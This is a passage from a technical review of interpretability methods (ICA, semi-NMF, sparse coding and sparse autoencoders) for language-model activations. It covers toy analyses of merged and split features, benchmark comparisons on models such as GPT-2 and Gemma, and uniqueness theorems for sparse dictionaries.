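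| Boxes | Excess kurtosis of the two sources | FastICA | Infomax | Flexible ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.88, 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Medium | 0.26, 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Large | 0.00, 0.08 | 0.31 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| Very large | 5.64, 5.64 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Infomax and FastICA did best on the very large boxes, which were the least sparse. This is strong evidence against sparsity as Daubechies and colleagues measured it, by the share of active voxels. But a map that is active almost everywhere is sparse if we count its few inactive voxels instead. ICA treats the two descriptions alike because it subtracts the mean. Calhoun and colleagues themselves note that a measure of sparsity depends on which value counts as zero.

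They also corrected a second argument, in which Daubechies and colleagues described two components as sparse and Gaussian and showed that ICA separated them. Separating Gaussian components would be impossible if ICA relied on independence. But each component was a mixture of a wide and a narrow Gaussian, with an excess kurtosis above 3, so ICA should have been able to separate them using independence.

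The reply settles the simulations, I think it is fair to say, but its new experiments did not include brain scans.

On real scans, later evidence favours sparsity. Xie, Douglas and colleagues, in *Decoding the Encoding of Functional Brain Networks*, used 304 scans of 51 people to predict whether a person was watching a video, listening to a cue or resting. Predictions from L1 sparse codes were more accurate than those from four versions of ICA, including the flexible one, and predictions from NMF were the least accurate. However, accurate prediction doesn't prove that a method found the true sources.

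Boukouvalas, Adalı (a co-author of the reply) and colleagues treat independence and sparsity as separate aims. They add an L1 penalty to the flexible ICA algorithm, with a weight that sets how much sparsity matters. On simulated sources, the penalty helped when the sources were very sparse and hurt when they were less so. They chose the weight that worked best on simulated data, which is harder to do when the true sources are unknown. *Sparsity and Independence*, a follow-up by Boukouvalas, Levin-Schwartz, Calhoun and colleagues, offers guidance for that situation.

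### Features in a hierarchy

Suppose the miniature layer's first feature means "this is about a labrador" and its second means "this is about a dog". The dog feature is on in 10% of inputs, and the labrador feature is on in half of those. The layer then produces (0, 0) in 90% of inputs, (0.707, 0.707) in 5% and (1.707, 0.707) in 5%.

| Dictionary | Average L0 | Average L1 |
|---|---|---|
| "Dog" and "labrador" (the write directions) | 0.15 | 0.150 |
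| "Dog" and a merged "dog and labrador" | 0.10 | 0.142 |

Sparse coding favors the merged direction, even though the dictionary has the right number of directions. The "dog" coefficient is then zero for every labrador. Chanin and colleagues described this effect, called absorption, in SAEs in 2024. In their example, a latent for words starting with S doesn't activate on the word "short", because a latent for "short" already includes the "starts with S" direction.

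Dorrell proves that this will happen at any angle between the two directions. In an optimal dictionary of two directions at angle θ, −cos θ must lie within the range that one feature's normalized coefficient covers while the other feature is off. The normalized coefficient is the coefficient minus its mean, divided by the distance from the mean to the minimum. For the original, independent features, the range is −1 to 9, so every angle satisfies the condition. But "labrador" is always off when "dog" is off, so its range is only −1, and −cos θ equals −1 only if the directions are identical.

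ICA merges the features too. Using kurtosis, it returns directions at about 22° and 46°, close to the merged direction at 22.5° and the dog direction at 45°. "Labrador" and "dog of another breed" are nearly independent, with a correlation of −0.05, while "labrador" and "dog" have a correlation of 0.69. Ordinary NMF allows the true directions and many others, but choosing the smallest cone gives the merged pair.

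The methods agree because two mutually exclusive features with the merged directions would produce exactly the same activation vectors as the hierarchical features. A method with a prior that favours hierarchies, such as a Matryoshka SAE, could return the hierarchical features instead, but we could not tell from the activations which description is correct.

Dorrell also checked an SAE trained on GPT-2 small. Among 3,700 latents, no pair broke the condition on text like the training data. Some pairs did break it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, and those pairs tended to be hierarchical. For instance, a latent for French loan words was active on so much of the French text that it was on whenever a certain grammatical latent was. The absence of such pairs on the training text is therefore expected from the objective, and is not evidence that the network lacks hierarchies.

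### Features that occur together

If the two features are always on together at the same strength, the only non-zero activation vector is (1.707, 0.707). ICA, sparse coding and one-factor NMF all return its direction. This is a mistake if later layers use the features separately, but the activation vectors don't show whether they do.

The assumptions conflict when two features usually occur together but each sometimes occurs alone. Suppose both features are on in 9% of inputs, and each is on alone in 1%. Sparse coding with coefficients of either sign selects the PCA axes, because the average L1 norm of the coefficients is 0.192 for those axes and 0.200 for the write directions. One axis measures the pair, and the sign of the coefficient on the other shows which feature is on when only one is. ICA based on kurtosis returns the same axes.

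A non-negative code rules this out, because it can't use one axis in both directions. Among pairs of directions with non-negative coefficients, the write directions have the smallest L1 and form the smallest cone. If the reconstruction has to be exact, inputs with a single feature fix the edges of that cone, however rare they are. An SAE with a third latent would lose this advantage, because giving the pair of features its own direction lowers the average L1 to 0.186.

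### Independent features that are usually on

Independence and sparsity conflict most clearly when each feature is independent and on half the time. After subtracting the mean, the coefficients on the write directions are always 0.5 or −0.5, so the L1 norm is always 1. On the PCA axes, every input has only one nonzero coefficient and the average L1 norm is 0.653, so sparse coding returns those axes. ICA finds the features if its objective rewards departures from a Gaussian in either direction, because the features have an excess kurtosis of −2, compared with −1 along the PCA axes in whitened space. Infomax set up for sharply peaked distributions fails, as it did on the large boxes.

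If the features are on 90% of the time, ICA works as well as it did at 10%, because switching "on" and "off" only changes the sign of each centred source. An SAE can make the same switch with its decoder bias. If the bias is (1.707, 0.707), each latent represents the absence of a feature and its write direction is opposite to that feature's direction. The average L1 then drops from 1.8 to 0.2.

Dorrell's analysis of a single varying quantity helps explain the pairs of opposite latents that Sun and colleagues found. When the penalty is very small, an optimal SAE represents the quantity with one latent if more than half the inputs share its lowest value. Otherwise, it sets the bias at the median and uses two opposite latents, each active on at most half the inputs.

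For NMF, how often features are on matters only because it affects the number of pure examples, which are inputs with exactly one feature on. If two features are each on 90% of the time, 18% of inputs are still pure examples. With 20 such features, a given feature would be the only one on in about one input in 10¹⁹.

### Features on a circle

Some language models represent the seven days of the week in a circle. Suppose the days are evenly spaced on a unit circle centered at the origin of a plane. The right description is the plane and an angle within it, but all three methods return separate directions.

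ICA cannot single out any axes in the plane, because the variance and the excess kurtosis (−1.5) are the same along all of them. The axes it returns depend on the starting point and on random variation in the sample. The coefficients on those axes aren't independent, because their squares always add up to a constant.

Semi-NMF needs at least three directions to represent every point on a circle around the origin, because its coefficients must be non-negative. Any three directions that surround the origin are enough. Ordinary NMF can't represent the circle because some of the circle's points have negative coordinates.

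A sufficiently wide SAE returns seven latents, one for each day. Dorrell explains that if an input uses two latents, replacing them with one that points straight at the input lowers the L1 penalty. So with enough latents, the best dictionary has one direction for every ray of data leading out from the bias. The seven latents are easy to name, but in the code, Monday is no more similar to Tuesday than to Thursday. Only the angles between the write directions preserve the order of the days. For a quantity that varies continuously around a circle, such as the time of day, larger dictionaries divide the circle more finely until all the reconstruction errors fall below a threshold set by the penalty.

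### The assumptions side by side

| Assumption | What it determines | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Independence (ICA) | A square dictionary, up to order, scale and sign, if at most one source is Gaussian | Mixes correlated features; finds no more directions than dimensions; picks arbitrary axes for a circle |
| Non-negativity (NMF, semi-NMF) | A cone that contains the data, but its edges only with help from zeros or a smallest-cone rule | Allows cones that are too wide; merges features that lack pure examples |
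| Sparsity (sparse coding) | A code for each input, even in an overcomplete dictionary, and the dictionary itself if features are rare and seldom coincide | Merges features that occur together; prefers the wrong axes for features that are often on |
| Non-negativity and sparsity (SAE) | A narrow cone with few active directions per input | Absorbs general features into specific ones; splits signed quantities into opposite pairs and circles into many latents |

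## Tests on language models: independent components, semi-NMF factors and sparse autoencoders

In the miniature layer, we knew the features' directions and could check each method against them. Nobody knows these directions for a language model, so researchers have to judge dictionaries indirectly. Some tests measure how well a short description predicts when a direction is active. Others check whether a few directions are enough to classify texts, or whether changing a direction alters the model's output in the expected way.

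### Scoring directions by their explanations

The first broad comparison came from Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They trained SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small language model whose activation vectors have 512 dimensions. They compared the SAE latents with the residual stream's own axes, random directions, PCA and ICA. To score 150 directions from each dictionary, they used a procedure developed at OpenAI:

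1. Record the direction's activation on every token in 50,000 text fragments of 64 tokens each.
2. Take the 20 fragments with the highest activations, show five of them to GPT-4, and ask it what the direction responds to.
3. Give the description to GPT-3.5 and ask it to predict the activation on each token of ten more fragments, five with high activations and five chosen at random.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. This is the score.

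The first five latents in one SAE scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The third latent's description, the letter W and words beginning with it, is easy to apply to new text. The second latent's description, "actions performed by a subject or object", is so broad that it predicted nothing.

On average, SAE latents scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers, and ICA came second. The gap narrowed with depth, with SAEs and ICA about level in layer 4 and SAEs having hardly any advantage in the last layer. The residual stream's own axes did no better than random directions, as expected in a space without preferred axes.

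Cunningham and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations for the SAEs' lead. The SAEs had 1,024 latents, twice as many as the other methods could return, but SAEs with fewer latents than dimensions scored about as well. SAE latents are zero on most tokens and ICA coefficients rarely are, but keeping only the strongest ICA and PCA coefficients active on each token closed only a small part of the gap. The SAEs also stayed ahead when all the test fragments were random, although every method's score fell.

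The explanation score measures how well a sentence or so of English predicts a direction's activations, but not whether the network uses the direction. To test that, Cunningham and colleagues ran a larger model, Pythia-410M, on pairs of sentences that differed in one person's name, and copied coefficients from one run into the other. Copying a few SAE coefficients changed the model's predictions as much as copying a larger number of PCA coefficients. They did not try this with ICA.

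Their ICA baseline was also weaker than it could have been. Because ICA converged slowly, they fitted it to about 4 million activation vectors but trained the SAEs on 5 to 50 million. Liu and Han add that the 2023 code used an unoptimised version of FastICA that ran on a CPU instead of a GPU. The smaller dataset probably mattered less, since Liu and Han needed only a million vectors per layer for their own ICA. They had much more trouble getting the algorithm to converge at all.

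### Getting FastICA to converge

In *ICA Lens* (June 2026), Liu and Han fitted ICA to every layer of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, using a million residual-stream activation vectors per layer. They also fitted it to each model's token embeddings, which don't depend on context.

FastICA normally stops when every component's vector has almost stopped changing from one round to the next. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a few components may keep oscillating, and then the whole layer fails even if the rest have settled. Only 2 of GPT-2's 12 layers passed this test on unmodified activations. Liu and Han made three changes:

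- **Row normalisation.** They divide each activation vector by its length before centring and whitening, so that a few very long vectors cannot dominate the fit.
- **A relaxed convergence rule.** If the strict test fails, they accept a layer when 95% of its components have settled, and mark the others as unstable.
- **Refitting.** If a layer still fails, they halve the number of components and try again, down to a minimum of 16.

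The table shows how many GPT-2 layers passed with the first two changes.

| Data | All components must settle | 95% is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Original activation vectors | 2 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Normalised activation vectors | 8 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

Most of the improvement came from normalisation, which made the algorithm converge better. The step from 8 to 10 came from a looser standard.

Convergence doesn't show that the components are right. With only 1,000 normalised activation vectors, 9 layers passed the strict test, more than passed with a million vectors. In a 768-dimensional space, so few points will look non-Gaussian along many directions by chance, and FastICA can converge to those directions.

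Normalisation also makes ICA's independence assumption less accurate. When both features in the miniature layer are on, the activation vector (1.707, 0.707) has length 1.848. Dividing by that length reduces each feature's coefficient from 1 to 0.541. A feature's coefficient now depends on which other features are active, so features that were independent no longer are. The effect of any one feature should be smaller in a real activation vector, which combines many.

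### Labelling the components

To test whether people could interpret the components, Liu and Han randomly chose 50 converged components from each model. An annotator looked at the tokens on which a component was strongest, proposed a label, and tested it by writing new sentences that should or should not activate the component. If the results didn't fit, the annotator revised the label. An ICA component can be positive or negative, but each label covered only the sign with the strongest example.

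One component in GPT-2's first layer, labelled "After", had a coefficient of −22.7 on the word "after" in a sentence about a puppy running after a ball, and 1.5 when "through" replaced "after". Another, labelled "Gaming language", had a coefficient that reached 21.5 in a sentence of advice to video-game players but only 0.2 in a sentence with the same structure about leaving dinner.

The annotators labelled 127 of the 150 components with high confidence, 8 with medium and 7 with low confidence, and could not label the other 8. Fifty-four components responded mainly to particular words and 33 to short phrases. Others tracked sentence structure, the topic of a document, or repetition of earlier text.

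Liu and Han describe the annotators as experts, but do not name them or say how many there were. The annotators did not label random directions or SAE latents by the same procedure, so we don't know how many labels such persistent annotators would have found for meaningless directions.

Their list of labels contains a partial substitute for this control, because a few of the ICA components in the sample are nearly Gaussian, as random directions are. Sorting the list by excess kurtosis gives the following counts.

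| Excess kurtosis | High confidence | Medium | Low | No label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Above 2 | 126 | 8 | 4 | 2 |

The annotators did not find convincing labels for everything, which is encouraging. But the first row has only ten components, and the annotators could see each component's kurtosis while they worked.

A second expert then checked the 127 high-confidence labels by writing new pairs of sentences and scoring each label from 0 to 10. The expert judged 121 labels supported and 6 partly supported, and gave 112 a score of at least 8. This check was not blind, because the second expert started from the first label. Some suggested revisions were substantial. For example, the expert changed "Scientific research, Citation" to "scientific reference-title final period", which describes a punctuation mark rather than a topic, but gave the original label a 9.

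### Kurtosis and context

Liu and Han also measured how much text a component depends on. For each component, they took the tokens on which it was strongest, typically about 20, and removed the text before each one. They then restored that text one token at a time until the component was again among the 15 strongest on the target token, with its original sign. The component's effective receptive field is the average number of tokens this took, including the target token. The test stopped at 11 tokens.

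Components with higher kurtosis tended to need less context. The rank correlation between kurtosis and context length ranged from −0.41 to −0.50 across the three models. The "After" component has an excess kurtosis of 298 and needs only its own token. A Gemma component for referring back to one of two recently introduced alternatives has an excess kurtosis of 9.8 and needs 8.6 tokens on average. Components that needed a lot of context were often most common in the middle layers.

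This may explain an earlier finding by Cunningham and colleagues that directions with higher kurtosis tended to get slightly better explanation scores. A direction that responds to one word is off most of the time, which gives it high kurtosis, and its strongest examples make the pattern obvious. If this is right, part of ICA's success with annotators comes from favouring features that are easy to describe, although features that depend on a whole paragraph may matter just as much to the network.

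### Sparse probing

Labels depend on people's judgement, so Liu and Han also used two tests from SAEBench, a collection of standard tests for SAEs. The first, sparse probing, measures whether a dictionary concentrates the information about a concept in a few coefficients. For a concept such as "this news article is about world affairs", it works as follows:

1. Average each coefficient over the tokens of every article.
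2. Rank the coefficients by how much their averages differ between world news and other news in the training set.
3. Train a linear classifier on the top k coefficients alone.
4. Measure its accuracy on new articles.

The test uses only read directions, because it writes nothing back into the model. SAE latents are never negative, so Liu and Han split each ICA and PCA coefficient into a positive part and a negative part to make the comparison fair.

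ICA's average performance over eight datasets and two layers per model was competitive with that of publicly available SAEs and consistently better than that of PCA and ITDA, which builds its dictionary from activation vectors. Liu and Han plot these results as curves without giving exact figures. The comparison with PCA is the most informative for choosing axes. The two methods return similar numbers of directions, so the difference suggests that non-Gaussian directions are better for this purpose than directions of large variance.

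The SAEs had larger dictionaries and more training data than ICA, and both differences favoured the SAEs. ICA returns at most 768 components for GPT-2 and 2,304 for Gemma, while the Gemma SAE had about 16,000 latents. A larger dictionary lets the test choose its k coefficients from more candidates. The Gemma SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection for which Google researchers trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens, while ICA used a million activation vectors.

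Liu and Han also tested whether dictionary size alone explained the results. They ran Matryoshka SAEs on one Gemma layer, using only the first part of each nested dictionary, and these smaller dictionaries scored below ICA. An SAE trained from scratch on the same million vectors, with as many latents as ICA has components, would have been a cleaner comparison.

### Targeted perturbation

A classifier can use information that the dictionary doesn't separate well, so the second test, targeted probe perturbation, measures the effect of removing part of the code. It starts with a separate classifier for each class, such as world news, sport and business. For the target class, it sets the N most relevant coefficients to zero, rebuilds the activation vector, and runs all the classifiers again. With a good dictionary, this lowers the accuracy of the target classifier without changing that of the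 others, and the score is the difference between these effects. Unlike sparse probing, this test also depends on the write directions, which determine what is removed from the activation vector.

ICA did better than the public SAEs in all three models when N was small or moderate, but not at N = 500. Liu and Han explain that 500 coefficients are a much larger share of an ICA dictionary than of an SAE dictionary. Even counting positive and negative coefficients separately, GPT-2 has at most 1,536 ICA coefficients, so removing 500 takes out about a third of them, compared with 3% for a 16,000-latent SAE.

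The score measures effects on classifiers the researchers trained, not on the text the model writes. Liu and Han caution that the score is sensitive to the benchmark's settings and advise against relying on it alone.

### Overlap between ICA and SAEs

If independence and sparsity lead to the same features, ICA components should point in the same directions as SAE latents. Liu and Han compared each component's write direction with the closest SAE write direction in the same layer, using absolute cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

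Among the 50 Gemma components in the labelling study, similarity to the nearest SAE latent ranged from 0.09 to 0.73, with a median of 0.43. The figures for GPT-2 and Qwen were close to these. A random direction in 2,304 dimensions would have a similarity of about 0.09 to the nearest of 16,000 other random directions. The typical component is therefore much closer to an SAE latent than chance would explain, but it is not the same direction.

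For the components with the least overlap, the nearest SAE latent was inactive on the token where the component was strongest, but for those with more overlap it was often active. A close match could also show that a public label was wrong. Liu and Han labelled one Gemma component "female-centered narrative", while the public label for the nearest latent was about affirmation and encouragement. The ICA label fits the latent's activations better. They were 99.5 on a sentence about a woman's enthusiasms, 77.0 when "he" replaced "she", and 40.75 on a sentence about a man who likes cars and football.

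In a sentence about withdrawing money, the strongest SAE latents tended to peak on one token, while some ICA components stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". Part of this difference is due to the encoder, since an SAE sets weak responses to zero and ICA doesn't.

ICA cannot return more components than its input has dimensions. *Future projects*, a page on the ICA Lens website, proposes getting around this limit by fitting ICA to different kinds of text and comparing the components.

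### Semi-NMF on neuron activations

Liu and Han worked with the residual stream. Shafran and colleagues instead applied semi-NMF to the hidden neurons of the multilayer perceptrons in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small. If a lists the activations of these neurons for one token, the perceptron's output is

W_V a = Σⱼ aⱼ vⱼ

where vⱼ, column j of the matrix W_V, is the direction that neuron j adds to the residual stream. Semi-NMF approximates each vector a as a non-negative combination of factors. A factor z is therefore a pattern of neurons that are active together, and W_V z is what the pattern adds to the residual stream. One can read off which neurons make up a factor, and the code shows which tokens use it.

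Shafran and colleagues used 100, 200, 300 or 400 factors per layer. They kept the largest 1% of each factor's entries in Llama and Gemma, and 5% in the smaller GPT-2. So each Gemma factor combines about 92 of the layer's 9,216 neurons. Keeping 10% instead lowered the steering scores slightly and had mixed effects on detection.

Their training set was very small and unusually tidy. They picked 20 concepts from Neuronpedia, a public website of SAE latents and their labels, and had GPT-4o-mini write ten sentences about each. All the activation vectors came from these 200 sentences.

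Shafran and colleagues compared the factors with two kinds of SAE. The first kind matched semi-NMF in size and data, with 100 latents trained on the same 200 sentences. They trained 252 of these SAEs to find good settings, but had trouble avoiding both dead latents and latents that were active too often. The second kind was public SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, which were far larger, had been trained on far more text, and described the perceptron's output instead of its neurons. They sampled 100 latents per layer from these public SAEs.

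### Concept detection

The concept detection score measures whether a direction responds to text that matches its description. GPT-4o-mini describes a factor from the tokens that use it most. It then writes five sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. Shafran and colleagues find the token in each sentence whose activation vector is most similar to the factor, and average these similarities over each set of five. The score is

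log(average similarity on matching sentences / average similarity on neutral sentences)

A score of zero means the factor doesn't distinguish the two sets. With 100 factors, more than three quarters scored above zero in each layer that Shafran and colleagues tested in Llama and Gemma. The average score in Llama was 2.99 in the first layer, 0.81 in layer 12 and 0.48 in the last. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.48 means the similarity is about 1.6 times as high on matching sentences as on the other set.

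Semi-NMF scored about as well as the public SAEs, or better, and it beat the SAEs trained on the same sentences. This is good evidence that semi-NMF works better than SAEs with only a few thousand tokens. It is weaker evidence about which method is better with plenty of data, since SAEs are not designed for 200 sentences. The public SAEs had a different disadvantage, because their latents had to cover every kind of text, while the semi-NMF factors came from sentences written to express clear concepts.

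The score also treats each direction as both a read and a write direction. It measures the direction's similarity to the activation vector instead of using the SAE's own code, which would have removed weak responses.

### Steering

Shafran and colleagues used the steering test to check whether a direction affects the model's behaviour, which detection does not show. They gave the model the opening words "I think that" and strengthened one direction while it continued the text. They tried both signs and seven strengths, each defined by how much it changed the model's predictions. They generated eight continuations for each combination, or 112 texts per direction.

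GPT-4o-mini rated each text from 0 to 2 on two measures: how well it expressed the concept and how fluent it was. The main score was the harmonic mean of the two ratings, which is low if either rating is low. For each direction, Shafran and colleagues kept the best combination of strength and sign. They compared 50 of the ratings with human ones and found a rank correlation of 0.8.

In addition to SAEs, they tested difference-in-means, a supervised method. For each concept, it averages the activation vectors from 72 sentences that express the concept, does the same for 72 neutral sentences, and subtracts the second average from the first. Unlike semi-NMF and SAEs, it requires specifying the concept in advance.

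Semi-NMF scored higher than both kinds of SAE in every layer tested, and often matched or beat difference-in-means. Shafran and colleagues show the comparison in graphs and give exact figures only for semi-NMF. In Llama, its average score, out of a maximum of 2, was 0.10 in the first layer, 0.27 in layer 8, 0.31 in layer 16, 0.45 in layer 23 and 0.31 in the last. So even semi-NMF mostly failed to produce fluent text about the intended concept. The first layer was the hardest because changes there pass through the rest of the network and easily make the text incoherent.

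For later layers, the descriptions came from the words that each direction most promotes or suppresses. They therefore already reflect the direction's effect on the output, which makes success more likely. All the methods shared this advantage, but it makes the scores hard to interpret on their own, and there was no score for random directions to compare them with.

Shafran and colleagues left out PCA and ICA. They cited earlier work, including that of Cunningham and colleagues, as evidence that both methods do worse than SAEs at intervening on the model. But Cunningham and colleagues compared their interventions only with PCA. None of these studies compared semi-NMF with ICA.

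### Factoring the factors

Semi-NMF can also be applied to its own factors. Shafran and colleagues first found 400 factors in GPT-2 Small from sentences about units of time. They then factorized those into 200 more general factors, then 100, then 50. Factors for individual weekdays merged into factors for the middle and end of the week, which then merged into a single factor for days of the week. By contrast, an SAE's latents split into more specific ones as its dictionary grows.

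The weekday factors shared a core set of neurons, and each also had neurons of its own. Shafran and colleagues strengthened these groups separately in GPT-2 Large. Strengthening the core raised the model's next-token scores for all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Strengthening the neurons specific to Monday raised the score for "Monday" by 2.0 and lowered the other six. The same pattern held for the other days, with a few small exceptions. This is stronger evidence for the hierarchy than the labels are, because the neurons had the predicted effects on the output.

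A wider test used 873 sentences about objects and their parts. For each general factor, Shafran and colleagues collected the words that its more specific factors promoted and counted how many the general factor also promoted. The share was 46% in Llama and 37% in Gemma, compared with 5% and 0% for unrelated factors. The method itself produces some overlap, because the second factorisation rebuilds each specific factor as a sum of general ones, so the specific factor should share some of their effects. The comparison with unrelated factors does not rule out this explanation.

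### The network's own neurons

A perceptron's neurons already form a dictionary, which requires no extra training. Each neuron has a read direction, which determines when it is active, and a write direction, vⱼ. A perceptron usually has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SAEs improve on this dictionary.

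Ye and colleagues ran SAEBench on the neurons, on public SAEs trained on the perceptrons' outputs, and on transcoders. A transcoder is like an SAE, but it learns to predict a perceptron's output from the perceptron's input instead of reconstructing the output from itself. They also tested a version that keeps only the ten most active neurons for each token, and the neurons of a network with random weights. The results below are for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. The explanation score is a later version of the 2023 score and measures how well a description predicts whether a unit is active.

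| Dictionary | Sparse probing | Explanation score | Correlation removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.846 | 0.782 | 0.170 |
| Transcoder | 0.854 | 0.790 | 0.104 |
| Neurons | 0.827 | 0.710 | 0.041 |
| Ten most active neurons | 0.768 | 0.772 | 0.045 |
| Neurons with random weights | 0.798 | 0.679 | 0.004 |

The last column measures whether removing 20 units stops a classifier from relying on a misleading clue, such as a person's gender when the task is to identify their profession. SAEs did clearly better on this test in both Gemma and Llama, although Ye and colleagues found the score highly unstable. The differences in sparse probing were well within the margin of error.

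The random network's neurons have learned nothing about language, yet they came within five percentage points of the SAE in sparse probing. Much of a high probing score therefore reflects how easy the classification task is with any large set of coefficients. This is a reason for caution about Liu and Han's result that ICA is competitive with SAEs, though their comparison with PCA shows that the choice of directions makes some difference.

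Another test measures whether an edit can change one fact, such as a country's continent, without changing others, such as its capital. Edits to the Gemma SAE changed the intended fact only 0.2% of the time, and edits to the neurons did little better, at 1.2%. The SAE edits left the other facts unchanged 98.5% of the time, but this is no sign of success, because an edit that changes nothing also leaves the other facts unchanged.

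This study didn't match sizes either. Gemma's layer has 9,216 neurons, and the SAE has 16,384 latents. The table also leaves out an advantage of the neurons, which together reproduce the perceptron's output exactly, while the SAE captured 70% of its variance. But the ten most active neurons captured only 16%, so the neurons don't provide the short description of each input that a sparse dictionary is meant to give.

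One of the researchers also judged 50 units from each dictionary, without knowing which dictionary a unit came from, by reading ten texts that activated it. The researcher could interpret 27 of the transcoder latents, 15 of the SAE latents and 14 of the neurons, or 18 of the neurons when only the ten most active stayed on. The transcoder's lead came mostly from units that respond to superficial patterns such as a particular word.

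These counts are far below the 142 of 150 ICA components that Liu and Han's annotators gave some label. But those annotators could test their ideas on new sentences and revise them, while Ye and colleagues' annotator could only read, so the gap doesn't show that ICA components are easier to interpret than SAE latents. Only a study that used the same procedure for both methods could show which are easier.

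The methods had similar scores but found mostly different directions. When Ye and colleagues compared the write directions of the neurons with those of the transcoder latents, only 527 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9, and 66% of the latents had no neuron with a similarity above 0.3. Ye and colleagues could not tell whether the transcoder had separated features that the neurons mix together or had introduced directions that the layer does not use.

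## Whether a sparse dictionary is unique and repeatable

Different methods can return different directions because they make different assumptions. But SAEs of the same kind, trained on the same data, also learn different dictionaries if their weights start from different random values. Perhaps the data don't determine a single sparse dictionary, or perhaps they do and training doesn't reliably find it.

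### When the dictionary determines the code

Suppose first that we know the dictionary D, which has m directions in d dimensions, and that each input uses at most k of them. Such a code is called k-sparse. Whether codes are unique depends on the spark of D, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent:

spark(D) = min ‖z‖₀ over all z ≠ 0 with Dz = 0

If two different k-sparse codes gave the same activation vector, their difference would have at most 2k nonzero entries, and D would map it to zero. This is impossible if spark(D) is greater than 2k, so every k-sparse code is unique under that condition.

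In the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, any two directions are independent and any three are dependent, so the spark is 3. Only codes with one active feature are guaranteed to be unique, which is why the features at 0° and 144° together gave an activation vector that the feature at 72° could produce alone.

In d dimensions, random directions almost always have a spark of d + 1, the largest possible for an overcomplete dictionary. In GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, codes are then unique for k up to 384, far more latents than SAEs use per token. But independent directions can still be nearly dependent, and then a little noise changes the code a lot. Computing the spark of a given dictionary is also intractable in general. *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency* (Wang, Quach and colleagues, 2025) lists two common substitutes, coherence and the restricted isometry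 property.

The coherence μ is the largest absolute cosine similarity between two different directions. If μ(2k − 1) is less than 1, the spark is greater than 2k. Coherence is easy to compute, but this test is too strict for SAEs. Any set of 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions has a coherence of at least 0.035, so the test cannot guarantee unique codes for k above 14.

A dictionary has the restricted isometry property if it roughly preserves the length of every sparse code. For unique codes, only the lower half of this property matters:

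‖Dv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2k nonzero entries

where γ is a positive constant. Two k-sparse codes whose reconstructions differ by ε can then differ by at most ε/γ. In the miniature layer γ is 0.541, so if two reconstructions are 0.1 apart, their codes are at most 0.185 apart. Verifying the property exactly means checking every set of 2k directions, which is impractical for a large dictionary.

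### When the data determine the dictionary

Usually the dictionary is unknown too. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, prove that the same spark condition is still enough if the data are rich enough. They assume that every data point is exactly Da for some k-sparse code a. Any dictionary of m directions that rebuilds such data with k-sparse codes must equal D, up to the order, scale and sign of the directions.

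To prove this for k = 1, take m inputs, each with a different feature on. A second dictionary must reconstruct each input from one direction, so that direction must be parallel to the input's feature. Two features cannot share a direction in the second dictionary, because they would then be parallel to each other and the spark would be 2. The second dictionary therefore has the same directions as the original, in some order.

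For larger k, the inputs that use the same k features span a k-dimensional subspace. With enough such inputs, at least k of them must also use the same k directions in the rival dictionary, so those directions span the same subspace. Hillar and Sommer show that if the subspaces match for every set of k features, the individual directions in the two dictionaries must match as well.

This takes a lot of data. The general construction uses k·C(m, k)² inputs, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k features from m. If the strengths are random, k + 1 inputs for each combination are enough, which is about 450 million inputs for 100 features with five on at once. For 16,384 features with 64 on at once, there are about 10¹⁸⁰ combinations, while SAEs train on billions of tokens at most.

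These numbers are sufficient but may not be necessary. The requirement that every combination occurs is a more serious limitation, since many features of text exclude each other. Donoho and Stodden's theorem for NMF has a similar requirement. Comon's theorem for ICA requires neither sparsity nor a list of combinations, but it requires independent sources and recovers at most d directions.

Hillar and Sommer also describe an experiment in which researchers used a random projection to compress patches of natural images to half their size, then applied sparse coding. The learned dictionary looked like noise, but the compression had preserved the codes. When the researchers correlated the codes with the original patches, the familiar edge patterns appeared.

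### A theory of atomic features

Hillar and Sommer assume the dictionary's size and the number of active directions are known. SAE researchers know neither for a real network, and their dictionaries may be too small to hold every feature. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) ask what sparse dictionaries should have in common when both numbers vary.

They start from one postulate, a formal version of the linear representation hypothesis. For every text x, the model's representation is

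f(x) = Az(x)

where A has M directions of length 1 and z(x) is non-negative with at most K nonzero entries. A must also satisfy the lower restricted isometry property for codes with up to 2K entries. Peng and colleagues call the entries of z atomic features, or atoms.

The paper's first theorem gives conditions under which the atoms are unique. Every set of K atoms must occur together, with strengths varied enough that the codes don't all fit into a few lower-dimensional subspaces. Under these conditions, no other well-behaved dictionary can represent f exactly with fewer than K active directions per input. A dictionary with fewer than M directions must use at least 2K of them on some inputs, and one with exactly M directions and at most K active per input must be the atomic dictionary.

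The miniature layer shows why varied strengths matter. Its features always have strength 1 when on, so the third direction for "both at once" fits every input with both features on. If the strengths varied independently, the third direction would fit only inputs where the two strengths had one particular ratio. The formality of a text could plausibly vary in this way, but a feature that is either on or off would not.

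The second theorem, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, covers dictionaries with too few directions. Let pᵢ be the probability that atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these probabilities for all atoms after the m most common. If a dictionary of m directions has an error within a constant factor of the smallest possible, it approximately recovers every atom for which

pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

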